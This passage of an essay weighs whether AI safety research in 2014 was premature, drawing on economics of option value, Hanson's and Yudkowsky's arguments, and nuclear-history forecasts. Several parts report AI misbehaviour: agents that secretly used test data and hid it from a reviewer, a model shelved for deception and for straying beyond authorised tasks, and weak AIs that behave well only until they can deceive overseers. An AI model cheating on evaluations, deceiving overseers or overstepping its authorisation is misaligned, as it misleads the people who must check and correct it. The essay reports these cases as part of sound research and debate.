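Nuclear war or a pandemic could end civilisation before anyone builds AGI, and research on controlling AGI would then have been wasted. Even opponents of pure time preference accept this as a reason to discount. Stern's 0.1% represents only the yearly chance of human extinction from causes other than climate change. Discounting for this risk makes little difference over a few decades. At 0.1% a year, humanity had a 96% chance of surviving from 2014 to 2050. Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, takes 20% a century as a typical pessimist's estimate of the risk, and at that rate the chance was still 92%. Over three hundred years, the chances fall to 74% and 51%.

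Thorstad argues that preventing extinction in this century saves much less when the risk from other dangers is high, because one of them will probably kill everyone fairly soon anyway. In his simple model, every century of human life has the same value and the same risk of extinction. Humanity's future is worth only about four centuries if that risk is 20% a century, and nearly a thousand if it is 0.1%. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth of a percentage point is worth half a century of human life if the total risk is 0.2% a century, but only a hundredth as much if the total is 20%.

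So anyone who warns of many grave dangers weakens the case for preventing any one of them. In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2023) applies this argument to an estimate of the cost of reducing the risk of biological catastrophe by 1%. The most optimistic version of the estimate was between 12.5 cents and $5 per year of life saved. Allowing for a total risk of 20% a century raises the cost to between $50 and $200. If the spending reduces the risk only in this century, the cost is between $250 and $1,000, compared with about $100 for the best global health charities.

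One reply is that the risk may be high now but fall later, perhaps because people learn to manage dangerous technology. Suppose the risk is 20% a century for two centuries and 0.1% a century afterwards. Reducing this century's risk by a tenth, from 20% to 18%, is then worth about 16 centuries of human life, compared with a tenth of a century if the risk stays at 20% forever. Thorstad accepts the arithmetic but doubts that greater wisdom, greater wealth or settlements on other planets would make humanity so much safer. He mentions in a footnote that advanced AI might also end the dangerous period by managing the other risks, but says this raises too many questions to discuss there.

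That possibility matters a lot when the risk comes from AI. The forum essay *Extinction risk and longtermism* argues that superintelligent AI is a danger humanity might have to survive only once, whereas nuclear war can threaten every generation. If people control the first such systems, the risk may not return, and the systems might help to prevent other catastrophes. They might also create new dangers or make war more likely. But this reply matters even if we aren't confident that AI will make the world safer. If there is a one-in-ten chance that the risk falls as in the example above, and otherwise it stays at 20%, reducing this century's risk by a tenth is worth about 1.7 centuries on average, or 17 times its value in the simple model.

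The essay also objects to using a fixed yearly risk over very long periods. At Stern's 0.1% a year, humanity has less than one chance in 22,000 of surviving for ten thousand years, which the essay considers much too low. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng suggested that the right figure is at least ten times smaller. If 0.1% and 0.01% are equally likely, applying Weitzman's averaging to the risk of extinction instead of the interest rate gives about an 18% chance of surviving that long.

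Thorstad also argues that many estimates of the value of the future assume far more people than demographers expect. If birth rates settle below the level needed to replace each generation, only 20 to 30 billion more people may ever be born. That is far fewer than the trillions in some estimates, but still several times the number alive today.

He mainly argues against the claim that preventing extinction is astronomically more important than other good causes. The decision in 2014 did not depend on that claim. The invented research programme in the last section had a one-in-12,500 chance of preventing a catastrophe. If that catastrophe was extinction, and the risk is 20% in every century, the programme would save on average 1/2,500 of a century of humanity's future, or 400 million years of life for a population of ten billion.

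## Was it better to wait until more was known?

Someone who thinks a disaster in 2080 would be just as bad as one next year may still want to put off working to prevent it, because people will know more about it later. Economists have studied this reason for waiting since the 1970s. They use the term "option value" for the gain from keeping a choice open until more information arrives.

### When waiting pays

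In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered a tract of land that its owner could preserve or develop. The owner could preserve the land now and develop it later, but couldn't restore the wilderness after developing it. If the owner will later learn more about what the wilderness is worth, preserving it now has an extra value that an ordinary comparison of costs and benefits leaves out. *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (Henry, 1974) reached a similar result for a plan to build a ring road around Paris through public forests. Henry proved that planners who replace an uncertain future with its average make irreversible decisions too often, even if they don't mind risk.

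*Investment under Uncertainty* (Dixit and Pindyck, 1994) applied the same reasoning to business. *Investments of Uncertain Cost* (Pindyck, 1992) gives a simple example. A project costs $3 today, and next year it will cost either $2 or $4, with equal probability. The finished project is worth $3.20, so investing today earns 20 cents. An investor who waits, and goes ahead only if the cost falls, earns $1.20 half the time, or 60 cents on average.

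Waiting is worthwhile in this example because information about the cost becomes available whether or not anyone invests. Fisher (1997) showed in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* that the environmental and business versions of option value are mathematically the same, and that postponing a decision is valuable only if the decision-maker learns something by waiting.

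Pindyck's other example has the opposite result. The first phase of a project costs $1 and has a 50% chance of completing it. Otherwise, the project needs a second phase costing $4. The finished project is worth $2.80, less than its average cost of $3, so it looks like a bad investment. But an investor can pay for the first phase and give up if it isn't enough, which earns 40 cents on average. Waiting doesn't help, because the investor can only find out how hard the project is by doing the work.

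### Which choice was irreversible?

Delaying safety research avoids spending money that can't be recovered, but it risks a catastrophe that may also be permanent. Pindyck (2001), in *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics*, analyses the same conflict for pollution. In his example, a policy to stop emissions costs $2 billion and has a net benefit of $0.5 billion if the government adopts it today. The net benefit is $87 million higher if the government first waits ten years to find out how harmful the pollution is. But if the pollutant clears from the environment at 1% a year instead of 2%, so that the damage lasts longer, acting today is better by $162 million.

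The donors who were spending about $1.75 million a year in 2014 could have stopped in any later year, and most of the researchers could have found other work, whereas human extinction would have been permanent. This difference favours starting, but a year's delay does lasting harm only if people can't make up the lost year later, either because AGI arrives first or because the research has many steps that must be done in order.

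Pindyck also has a result that supports the sceptics. If the harm from pollution becomes more uncertain while its average stays the same, waiting becomes more attractive. Widening the range of possible harm from $10–$30 a ton to $0–$40 raises the gain from waiting from $87 million to $506 million. After ten years the government can still adopt the policy if the pollution proves serious, and it saves the whole cost if the pollution proves harmless. Someone in 2014 who was unsure whether AGI would be dangerous could have reasoned the same way, but only if AGI was certain not to arrive during the wait, and the surveys of the time did not show that it was.

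### Does the information arrive by itself?

Other economists replied to Arrow and Fisher that people can sometimes learn only by developing. An oil company can't find out whether there is oil off the California coast without drilling. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, accept that this strengthens the case for some development. However, they think such situations are unusual, because the main uncertainty is often about environmental damage, which scientists can study without building anything.

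Some of the information relevant to AI safety was going to arrive anyway. Companies and universities were building more capable AI for their own reasons, and their work would show what kind of machine it was. A safety researcher lost nothing by waiting for that. How hard such machines are to control is more like the number of phases in Pindyck's second project. If nobody had tried to control them, forty years of waiting would have left people just as unsure whether the problem takes five years to solve or fifty.

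Somebody has to fund the biologists who look for medicinal plants in a forest before anyone cuts it down, and Fisher and Hanemann do not claim that information about the environment arrives "without conscious planning or effort". In effect, they advise delaying the development while doing the research. For AI, the irreversible development is building AGI, and safety research is part of finding out whether to go ahead. Option value is therefore a better argument for delaying AGI than for delaying the research, particularly if other people will keep building AGI in the meantime.

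### Robin Hanson's case

Robin Hanson has made the fullest case for waiting. In AI Impacts' 2019 interview *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he said it was probably the wrong time to put much effort into AI risk. He argued that people would later know how AI systems were built, how customers bought them and how they fitted into the economy, and that resources saved until then would go further. He repeated the second point in his 2022 post *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?*, arguing that money invested today instead of spent on analysis will pay for far more analysis later.

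As in his review of Russell's book, he argued that safety work needs a concrete design. Engineers can work through a nuclear plant's possible failures before it is built because they can see from the plans which pipe might burst. He also said that a field is worth building only if building it takes roughly as long as the time until somebody needs it, so nobody in the year 1000 should have founded a field to study nuclear war.

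Hanson also expects people to control AI much as they control organisations. Firms and governments are already far more intelligent than any individual, and competition between them limits the harm they do. If an AI that scheduled taxis stopped sending them to passengers, the taxi firm would soon notice and replace it. An AI in charge of an army could do a lot of damage before its government cut off its supplies, but Hanson sees no reason to fear an AI coup more than one by human officers.

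Hanson accepts one exception, a sudden, local intelligence explosion, which he calls "foom". In this scenario, AI improving AI would quickly make a single system more powerful than the rest of the world. People would have to prepare early, because they could not predict when such a system would appear or correct it afterwards. Hanson considers foom possible but unlikely, because progress in most fields comes from many small improvements. For example, the best locomotives became faster fairly steadily from about 1800, and the few most-cited papers in any academic field receive only a small share of its citations.

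Hanson's view of progress also affects how he thinks about dates. Suppose AGI is two centuries away on average. If a single breakthrough could produce it in any year, the chance is 0.5% a year, or almost 10% over twenty years. If it needs thousands of small steps, it might take 10% more or less than two centuries, and the chance within twenty years is practically zero. Hanson believed that AGI was at least a century away and that progress was smooth, and his case for waiting needs both beliefs. The surveys before 2015 that asked for probabilities did not support the first belief.

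Finally, Hanson worried that if the public hears for decades that dangerous AI is about to arrive, it may not listen when the danger is real. Enthusiasts have been saying for fifty years that it is time to colonise space, and people have learned to ignore them. He would have preferred a hundred experts without the hundred thousand fans who repeat their warnings. This is a good argument against publicity, which is one of the few parts of early safety work that nobody can undo, but a much weaker one against quiet technical research.

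Hanson said that somebody always has to be asking whether it is time to start, and that those people need to know the subject well enough to answer. He thought 100 people were probably enough to study future problems in the abstract, and that even 10 might do. He also suggested a system for tracking AI progress so that people would know when to begin. Bostrom guessed that about six people worked in the field in 2014, which is fewer than even Hanson's lower figure. Hanson's argument doesn't justify that neglect, though it does count against the field's growth to about 1,100 people by 2025.

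The field needed perhaps 13 to 24 years to grow, so his own rule for building a field doesn't clearly favour waiting either, unless one shares his timeline.

### What his critics answered

Hanson wrote in 2017 that foom was still the main reason for society to worry about AI risk. Wei Dai, a writer on AI alignment, replied with *Some disjunctive reasons for urgency on AI risk*, which lists four other reasons. Property rights may not protect people from AIs that are far more capable than they are, even if no single AI takes over. Giving an AI the right values may make it much more expensive to build and run, so safe AIs may never catch up if unsafe ones reach the market first. AIs may gain control of the economy at a pace that is fast for humans, even if it is slow for AIs. Superintelligent AIs may follow soon after human-level ones and be able to change people's beliefs and values with propaganda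 or clever philosophy.

The worries about property and the economy explain how things could go badly without foom, but they don't show that anyone had to start safety research decades ahead. The point about cost is more relevant to timing, because if unsafe AI will be hard to displace once it is on the market, safety methods have to be ready before then, even if AI improves gradually.

Hanson replied, in the discussion below the list, that waiting still makes sense if there will be a warning and people can then put a lot of resources into the problem. He also claimed that solving a problem depends mostly on the total resources people devote to it, not on how long they take. Several readers disagreed. One noted that a thousandfold increase in resources has not made science a thousand times faster. Another compared AI safety to general relativity, which fifty Einsteins would not have discovered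 fifty times as quickly as one. A third thought extra people would help a great deal if the problem needed only one breakthrough, because each independent team would have its own chance of finding it. Nobody knows which of these descriptions fits AI safety.

Dai also pointed out that talent, unlike money, can't be saved. If a researcher declines to work on alignment today, the field doesn't gain an extra researcher in 2040. Donors can save, but Dai expected that once the danger was obvious, money would be plentiful and qualified researchers scarce. Rough arithmetic supports this. The $1.75 million spent in 2014 paid for most of the field. If donors had invested it at 5% a year instead, it would have grown to about $3 million by 2025, or about $2,700 for each of the 1,100 people then working in the field.

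Hanson answered that if nobody can move talent or money, there is nothing to discuss. His point is fair, since a researcher who skips AI safety can do something else worthwhile. But his answer changes the argument from saving resources for later to spending them on another cause now.

Much of the disagreement was about when AGI would arrive. Dai thought the safest methods might require solving philosophical problems that could take a century, in which case starting after a clear ten-year warning would be hopeless. Hanson doubted that philosophy would help much, and expected useful work to become possible once people could see the actual systems. Dai quoted an interview in which the researcher Paul Christiano gave a 15% chance that human labour would be obsolete within ten years and a 35% chance within twenty. Hanson called these "crazy extreme predictions" and offered to bet against them.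 Dai admitted to knowing no really good argument that AGI would arrive within a few decades.

In 2023 *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* objected to Hanson's comparison with the year 1500. It agreed that control was complicated in both cases, but argued that nobody in 1500 faced a danger that might arrive within a decade or two and kill everyone. Hanson replied in the comments that his critic was assuming a single AI already much better than all the others, and that the AI's power could not explain why its owners had failed to notice its early growth.

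### One budget or one project

Suppose Hanson is right that waiting makes research much cheaper. Say it becomes ten times cheaper, but there is a 10% chance that AGI arrives first and the research comes too late to be useful.

A donor can spend $1 million on research either now, when it buys one unit, or later, when it buys ten. The later research has a 90% chance of being done before AGI arrives, so waiting is better by nine units to one on average. It would still be better by two to one if the chance of AGI arriving first were 80%.

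Now suppose that a government is considering a single project that costs $1 million today or $100,000 later, and can easily afford either. Waiting saves about $0.9 million but gives up a 10% chance of getting the project's benefit. If the benefit is worth $5 million, waiting loses $0.5 million of it on average, which is less than the saving, so the government should wait. If the benefit is worth $20 million, waiting loses $2 million on average, so the government should start now. The two choices are equally good when the benefit is worth $9.1 million, about nine times today's cost.

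The prices and probabilities are the same in both cases, but the answers differ because the donor spends the savings on more research and gets ten times as much of it. The government needs only one project, so waiting saves it $0.9 million however valuable the project is, while the loss from being too late grows with the project's value. The donor's calculation is right when money for safety research is fixed, and the government's is right when there is enough to fund everything worth doing.

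For the world as a whole, 2014 was much more like the government's case. Even Elon Musk's gift the following year was tiny by the standards of governments or large companies. Doing some research early did not reduce the money available for research later. It may even have increased it, if early results persuaded other donors that the subject was respectable.

An individual donor with a fixed sum was closer to the first case, but even then nine to one overstates the advantage of waiting, because that ratio holds only if ten times as much research does ten times as much good. Suppose instead, as in the earlier example, that each tenfold increase in total effort adds 25 percentage points to the chance of success. Suppose also that other people will have done 100 researcher-years of work if AGI comes early and 10,000 if it comes late, and that the donor can add either 100 today or 1,000 later.

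Adding 1,000 researcher-years later, to an existing 10,000, raises the chance of success by about one percentage point, or 0.93 points after allowing for the 10% chance of being too late. Adding 100 today doubles the total if AGI comes early, which raises the chance of success by 7.5 points. Early arrival has a 10% chance, so this contributes 0.75 points, and the small benefit if AGI comes late brings the expected gain to 0.85 points. Waiting is still better, but only by 1.1 to one. A somewhat higher chance of early arrival, or a somewhat smaller fall in the cost of research, would reverse the result.

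### Research that AI can do

Some evidence now supports the idea that later tools would make safety research easier. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents try to reduce ten known faults in small language models, such as deception and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief). For each fault, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read the existing research, proposed a training method, tried it on the model for about half an hour, looked at the scores and tried again.

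The agents' best methods reduced all ten faults. On the tests where the agents were trying to raise scores, these methods closed 26% to 96% of the gap to a perfect score. The smallest improvement was for sycophancy and the largest was for reward hacking, which means exploiting a flaw in how someone measures success. The methods also worked on a test the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times as large. Chen and colleagues paid 28 experienced safety researchers to propose ideas for seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average.

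An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, compared with $150 for a human researcher. Running five agents for the full 48 hours cost less than $1,000, excluding the computers used for training. In an earlier experiment, Anthropic spent about $18,000 on 800 hours of work by nine agents. The agents developed a training method that closed 97% of the gap between a baseline and a model trained on correct answers.

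The comparison with people was not quite fair, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The human researchers had up to eight hours to develop an idea but could not test and improve it, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Even so, a tenfold fall in cost looks like a modest assumption for this kind of work, and a sceptic who predicted in 2014 that later researchers would do it far more cheaply was right.

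But the agents relied on earlier research. People had already identified the ten faults and built tests for them, such as HarmBench, a 2024 test of whether models comply with harmful requests, and MASK, a 2025 test of deception. The agents also read a survey of methods others had tried before they proposed anything. If every safety researcher had waited for cheap AI labour, the agents would have had no tests to improve on and far fewer methods to read about. Someone would have had to do that work first, either at $150 an hour or with agents that had no reliable way to tell whether they were succeeding.

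Chen and colleagues also detected cheating by the agents in 2.4% of 1,601 runs and excluded those cases. In some of them, an agent had used data from a test and hidden this from the automated reviewer. The researchers could catch this partly because they knew what a correct result should look like. For that reason, they chose problems with objective scores and left out harder ones, such as how people can supervise an AI more capable than they are.

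*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that AIs working on the harder problems could produce "catastrophically misleading safety cases", meaning arguments that a dangerous system is safe, even without trying to deceive anyone. People would have to judge this work, and they might share its errors or be unable to see them. Cheap labour doesn't help much with that, and a large volume of plausible but mistaken research could make it worse.

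Leaving safety research to AI could also leave little time to do it. The research will take much less human work only when AI can do much of what human researchers do, and by then AGI may be close. Developers would have to stop or slow down long enough to use the new tools on safety before using them to build more powerful AI. They would also need people who could choose the right problems and recognise a wrong answer, and nobody can train those people in the few months that might be left.

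## Would a clear warning come in time?

Anyone who puts off safety research needs a way to know when to begin. Hanson wanted people to track AI progress for this purpose, but most people who thought the work could wait never said what they were waiting for. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, argued in 2017 that they were waiting for a signal that would never come.

### Smoke without an alarm

Yudkowsky began with a psychology experiment from 1968. Bibb Latané and John Darley asked students to fill in a questionnaire and then let smoke into the room. Students who were alone reacted 75% of the time. Of eight groups of three, five did nothing, even when the smoke made them cough. Students sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke reacted only 10% of the time. Yudkowsky's explanation is that nobody wants to look frightened, so everyone acts calm and takes the others' calm as evidence of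 safety. He thought a fire alarm was weaker evidence of a fire than smoke under a door, but that people leave when they hear one because they know nobody will laugh at them for it.

Yudkowsky expected many signs of AGI but no clear warning, because people could dispute every sign. Researchers tend to judge how far away a technology is by whether they can see how to build it, and a technology two years away can feel much the same as one fifty years away. The few people at the front of a field know things that the average researcher learns only later. Researchers also judge difficulty by their current tools. He reckoned that one graduate student could do in a week almost anything that the whole field could do with neural networks five years earlier.

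He also doubted that confident forecasts of a distant AGI had much thought behind them. At a conference where most of a panel of famous researchers agreed that AGI was very far off, he asked for the least impressive thing they were sure AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them answered. One suggested a robot that could empty a dishwasher without breaking anything. The other suggested a score of 80% or 90% on a language test where the best result was then between 50% and 60%. A few months later a system scored about 70%, still below that range but closer to it.

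If Yudkowsky was right, people who planned to start later had no clear date on which to start. He had seen something similar among MIRI's donors, where people who intended to give "next year" quite often still intended to give "next year" a year later.

### The inventors who were wrong

One of Yudkowsky's examples is Wilbur Wright, who thought in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away and flew in 1903. The evidence is a speech Wright gave in Paris in November 1908, reprinted by Great Aviation Quotes: "I said to my brother Orville that men would not fly for 50 years". He was accepting a gold medal and explaining why he had stopped making predictions, so he may have exaggerated. In any case, he kept building aircraft. The years after 1903 are better evidence for Yudkowsky. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *I Have Today Seen Wilbur Wright and his Great White Bird*, the brothers made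 their first official public flights in 1908, so most people had no chance to see a working aeroplane until almost five years after the first one flew.

Another example is the physicist Enrico Fermi, who ran the first nuclear chain reaction in December 1942. In such a reaction, each uranium atom that splits releases neutrons that split further atoms. Early in 1939 Fermi had called this a "remote possibility". His colleague Isidor Rabi asked what that meant, and Fermi said ten per cent. Rabi replied that ten per cent was not remote if it meant they might die of it. The story comes from the physicist Leo Szilard, who was in the room but told it many years later.

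*Scientists with a secret*, a fuller account by the historian Weart, makes Fermi look less blind. He recognised the danger as soon as he heard that uranium could split, and by one account worked out how large a hole a kilogram of it would make in Manhattan. He doubted only that each split would release enough neutrons to keep the reaction going. By mid-March, his experiments and Szilard's had shown that each split released about two neutrons. Fermi's mistake lasted about two months, and he corrected it more than three and a half years before the reactor ran.

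Ernest Rutherford, then the world's leading nuclear physicist, made the most famous wrong forecast about atomic energy in September 1933. According to The Times, he told a meeting in England that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was "talking moonshine". *Nuclear Fission* (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens, 1986) quotes a more careful version, in which he spoke only of "the means at present at our disposal" and of present knowledge. That narrower claim was correct. His laboratory had split lithium atoms by firing protons at them, but only about one proton in a hundred million had any effect, so the machine used far more energy than it released.

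Rutherford was less dismissive at other times. Around 1930 he suggested to the secretary of Britain's Committee of Imperial Defence that such experiments might one day matter to the country's defence, and in 1936 he said publicly that neutrons opened up new possibilities. *Moonshine in Rutherford's brain* (2011) summarises the view of the historian John Jenkin, who thinks Rutherford deliberately played down atomic energy to postpone a dreadful weapon. Badash and colleagues attribute the remark to irritation with wild speculation. If Jenkin is right, the best-informed person in the field was publicly making forecasts he did not believe. That would be more worrying than an honest mistake for anyone who relies on experts to raise the alarm.

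In the usual telling, Szilard read the report in The Times and thought of the chain reaction at once, while waiting to cross a London street. The historian Jardine writes in *The man who dreamed of the atom bomb* that Szilard told the story in two ways. In one version the idea came immediately, on 12 September, and in the other it came after weeks of worrying. Jardine finds the later date, in early October, more plausible. Even on that date, the leading authority's forecast had lasted only a few weeks.

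But Szilard's idea lacked its most important part, an element that gives off two neutrons when it absorbs one. The patent he filed in 1934 relied largely on reactions in carbon and beryllium that do not work. British physicists thought the scheme unworkable, and Weart points out that they were right about the reactions Szilard was then considering. Szilard complained in 1935 that action would seem premature to many people "until it will be too late to take any action". He kept testing elements for three more years. On 21 December 1938 he wrote to the British Admiralty to withdraw the patent because he could not make the process work. That same month, chemists in Berlin found that uranium splits. This case supports Yudkowsky better than the examples he chose, because the man who had believed in the chain reaction longest gave up just as the missing element was found.

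### How much the examples prove

Yudkowsky picked these forecasts because they failed, so we cannot use them to estimate how often such forecasts fail. He accepts that people also said "fifty years" when the invention was fifty years away. A fairer test would include everyone who made a forecast, and Badash and colleagues come close to this for atomic energy.

They collected about forty years of remarks. In 1903 the chemist Frederick Soddy called the earth a storehouse of explosives that might only be waiting for a detonator. Vladimir Vernadsky, a Russian mineralogist, wrote in 1922 that people would certainly control atomic energy, perhaps soon and perhaps in a century. The American physicist Robert Millikan was convinced that the creator had made the world foolproof. In 1935 Frédéric Joliot-Curie used his Nobel lecture to predict explosive chain reactions, and the next year Niels Bohr said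 that the more physicists learned, the more remote the goal of using nuclear energy seemed. So far, this is what Yudkowsky would expect, since all of these people were eminent scientists and a government that listened to them could not have told which ones were right.

The same history also contains something very like a fire alarm. In 1934 the Soviet physicist Lev Landau said that charged particles looked hopeless as a way to release nuclear energy, but that if somebody found a reaction that was started by neutrons and released more of them, "one is all set". On 22 April 1939 a French team published an estimate that each uranium atom that split released 3.5 neutrons. Within four days a British minister had asked the Treasury and the Foreign Office to obtain all the Belgian uranium they could, and within a week German officials had met and decided to secure Germany's uranium stocks.

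The alarm did not convince many physicists, who still thought that a bomb, if anyone ever made one, would be a job for the next generation. Britain nearly abandoned its research before two refugee physicists calculated, in the spring of 1940, that a few kilograms of a rare form of uranium would be enough for a bomb. The governments that did respond mainly wanted to get the bomb, or to stop an enemy from getting it first. Still, the French result came more than six years before Hiroshima, and Bernstein (1987), in *Leo Szilard*, counts twelve years from Szilard's idea to the bomb.

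So a clear warning is possible, at least when scientists have a theory they can use to work out what to look for. Physicists knew what 3.5 neutrons per fission would mean before anyone had measured it. AI researchers have no such number, and in 2015 there was no theory from which anyone could have named a test result that would show AGI to be ten years away. A sceptic who planned to wait for such a result would not have known what to look for.

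### Responding without an alarm

Katja Grace (2021), who had led AI Impacts' surveys, replied that people seldom need a fire alarm, even for fires. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, people surrounded by calm actors stayed where they were even though an alarm was ringing. A 1979 fire at a British Woolworths killed ten people, all in the restaurant, where some customers had apparently wanted to finish their meals. Grace thinks people usually come to take a danger seriously as evidence builds up, discussion spreads and a few brave individuals risk embarrassment by speaking early. *Beyond fire alarms*, a summary of the argument, lists climate change, the ozone hole, COVID and nuclear weapons among the dangers that people took seriously without any one moment when worrying became acceptable.

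Grace is surely right that people can respond to a danger gradually. But she agrees that fear of embarrassment slows them down, and she doubts that the usual process is adequate. A gradual response works only if evidence starts to appear long before the danger does.

Many engineers expect a clear warning in time because they expect problems to show first in weak systems. A chatbot that lies to please its user does limited damage. Researchers can study the fault, find a way to train it out, and use the same method on the next model. Similarly, Hanson's taxi firm can notice that its AI has stopped sending taxis and fix the problem. If AI fails often but does little damage while it is weak, nobody needs to predict when AGI will arrive, and researchers who wait for real failures will target their work better than those who guess at them.

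This is the best reply to Yudkowsky, but it depends on four assumptions: the fault appears while the system is still too weak to do much harm, people notice it, researchers find a fix before stronger systems arrive, and the fix also works on those systems. The first assumption is doubtful for deception in particular, because an AI too weak to deceive its overseers successfully may behave well for that very reason. If so, its good behavior would be poor evidence of how stronger systems will behave.

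### The signs from 2012 to 2022

In 2012 a neural network from the University of Toronto cut the error rate in a large image-recognition contest from about 26% to about 15%. The result persuaded many researchers to take up neural networks, but Müller and Bostrom's polls of 2012 and 2013 gave much the same dates for AGI as the Oxford conference poll of 2011. The polls had different respondents, so they could have missed a small change. Spending on safety was still tiny in 2014, and its growth in 2015 owed more to Bostrom's book and Musk's money than to any advance in AI.

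In 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat one of the world's best Go players, a feat some people had expected to take another ten years. Yudkowsky thought this was more significant than a computer's victory at chess in 1997. The chess program used methods that were good for little else, whereas AlphaGo's were fairly general. But he admitted he could not show that it meant AGI within ten years, and anyone who preferred to could conclude that Go was easier than it looked. A year later the AI safety field still had only about 30 technical researchers.

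OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, could write passable prose and attempt new tasks after seeing a few examples. It alarmed some people who followed the field closely, but apparently not most researchers. In a 2022 repeat of the large 2016 survey, researchers gave AI even odds of outdoing people at every task by about 2059, only slightly earlier than the original survey's date of about 2061. Grace took the danger seriously, yet in 2021 she still called the AI of the day "a finicky and expensive bad writing generator".

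ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, had a much larger effect. When the surveyors asked again in 2023, researchers' timelines had shortened by about 30% in one year, according to Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, an essay by Toby Ord. Ord also cites Helen Toner's observation that many people who defend "long" timelines now expect human-level AI in ten to twenty years, which used to count as a short timeline. *What is an "AGI fire alarm"?* reports that some people saw ChatGPT as a partial alarm, because it made the public aware of what AI could do and was followed by much more attention to safety.

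Within five years, the average forecast for AGI on Metaculus, a website where members of the public predict events, fell from about 50 years away to about 5. This drop deserves some caution because the site's definition of AGI includes skill with robots, which many other definitions leave out. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* also warns that an average can move because different people are forecasting, even if no one changes their mind. But 80,000 Hours found that forecasts also shortened in every group of forecasters it reviewed.

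A fall like that ruins any plan to start just in time. Suppose somebody in 2020 accepted the 50-year forecast and thought a research field needed 13 years to grow. AGI would come in 2070, so work could begin in 2057. By 2025 the forecast date was 2030, so work should have begun in 2017. In five years the planner went from 37 years early to eight years late, with only a brief period in between when the forecast date was about 13 years away.

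Safety research grew much more slowly than the forecasts fell. According to the tally that found about 600 technical researchers in 2025, their number had grown by 26% a year since 2022, compared with an average of 21% a year since 2010. On these figures, the clearest warning so far sped up the field's growth only slightly. But governments did begin to take part. Britain, for example, founded what is now its AI Security Institute in 2023.

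### The warnings of 2026

The best recent evidence for the sceptics' side is OpenAI's decision to shelve the planned October release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model. Reuters reported in September 2026, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, that the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. It was more deceptive and had trouble staying within authorised tasks. In this case, tests found a fault before release, and the company gave up a launch because of it.

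But the delay was short. OpenAI released another model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. The tests also can't catch faults that nobody has thought to look for, as OpenAI had found earlier in the year with its long-running model.

People in the industry have also become much less afraid of looking foolish. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for a slowdown, and Elon Musk and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind backed the call. Yudkowsky had predicted that people would never be able to call AGI imminent without fear of embarrassment before it arrived. That seems to have been too pessimistic, unless AGI is now very close.

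He was right that people would not agree, and a government waiting for consensus could keep waiting. Axios reported in December, in *AI leaders beg*, that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had dismissed Amodei's more detailed November plan as "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. Ng has seen all these signs and still calls the warnings science fiction. Forecasters remain just as divided, with the Forecasting Research Institute's panel at 2050 and the AI Futures Project at 2027.

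Meanwhile AI is improving quickly. METR measures models by the length of the tasks they complete half the time, where length is the time a skilled person would need. METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year. It was about an hour in March 2025, and the best public models now manage up to 27 hours on a newer and harder set of tasks. If researchers take a year to understand a fault in one model, they may have to apply the fix to models that handle tasks ten times as long.

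Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) proposes requiring outside testing and letting governments block risky training. It also proposes making developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. At METR's rate, task lengths grow by 50% to 80% in that time, though the wait itself would slow the rate. Two or three months is long enough to run existing tests and perhaps to train out a familiar fault, since Chen and colleagues' agents needed at most two days for each fault in small models. It is much too short to train a researcher or to invent a method for a fault that nobody has seen before.

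Suppose everyone in 2014 had agreed to wait for the first sign that most of the field took seriously, and had started safety research when ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. A field of ten specialists that doubled every two years would have about 40 people at the end of 2026 and would reach 1,000 in 2036. It might have grown faster, since public alarm would have brought in more money, but experienced people would still have been scarce. Starting in 2022 would be early enough if the panel's median date is right, but about nine years too late if the AI Futures Project is right.

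## Was research done decades early of any use?

A head start of eight years is worth having only if people can do useful work in that time, and Ng denied that they could. Readers of Scott Alexander's blog made the same objection in 2015. They suggested that if Alan Turing had tried to solve computer hacking in 1945, he might have advised locking the punch cards in a box where German spies could not read them.

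In this story, Turing is as clever as anyone alive and correctly foresees that computers will hold secrets. His advice is sound for the machines of 1945 but useless later, because hacking depends on networks, passwords and software written by strangers, and nobody can design a defence for a network before networks exist. A talented safety researcher in 2005 may have been in the same position, because there was nothing yet to examine.

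Some of Turing's early work bears on hacking. In 1936 he proved that no general procedure can tell whether an arbitrary program will ever stop. In the 1980s the computer scientist Fred Cohen used similar reasoning to show that no program can reliably detect every computer virus. Turing's theorem still applies to today's computers because it covers all programs, though it has not itself prevented any hacking.

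Alexander answered the objection in an essay of 29 May 2015, which the forum thread *SSC Discussion* quotes. He was more than 95% confident that, if humanity survived, AI would eventually far surpass people and our existence would then depend on its goals. He was only about 50% confident that useful work could be done in 2015 and should start then. He wrote that the aim was to find problems that affect broad classes of mind, such as all those that learn from reward, so that later engineers would not lose time rediscovering them. Nobody was trying to program a conscience for an AI of 2075. He thought people had already found several such problems that were far from obvious.

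### Predictions of failure

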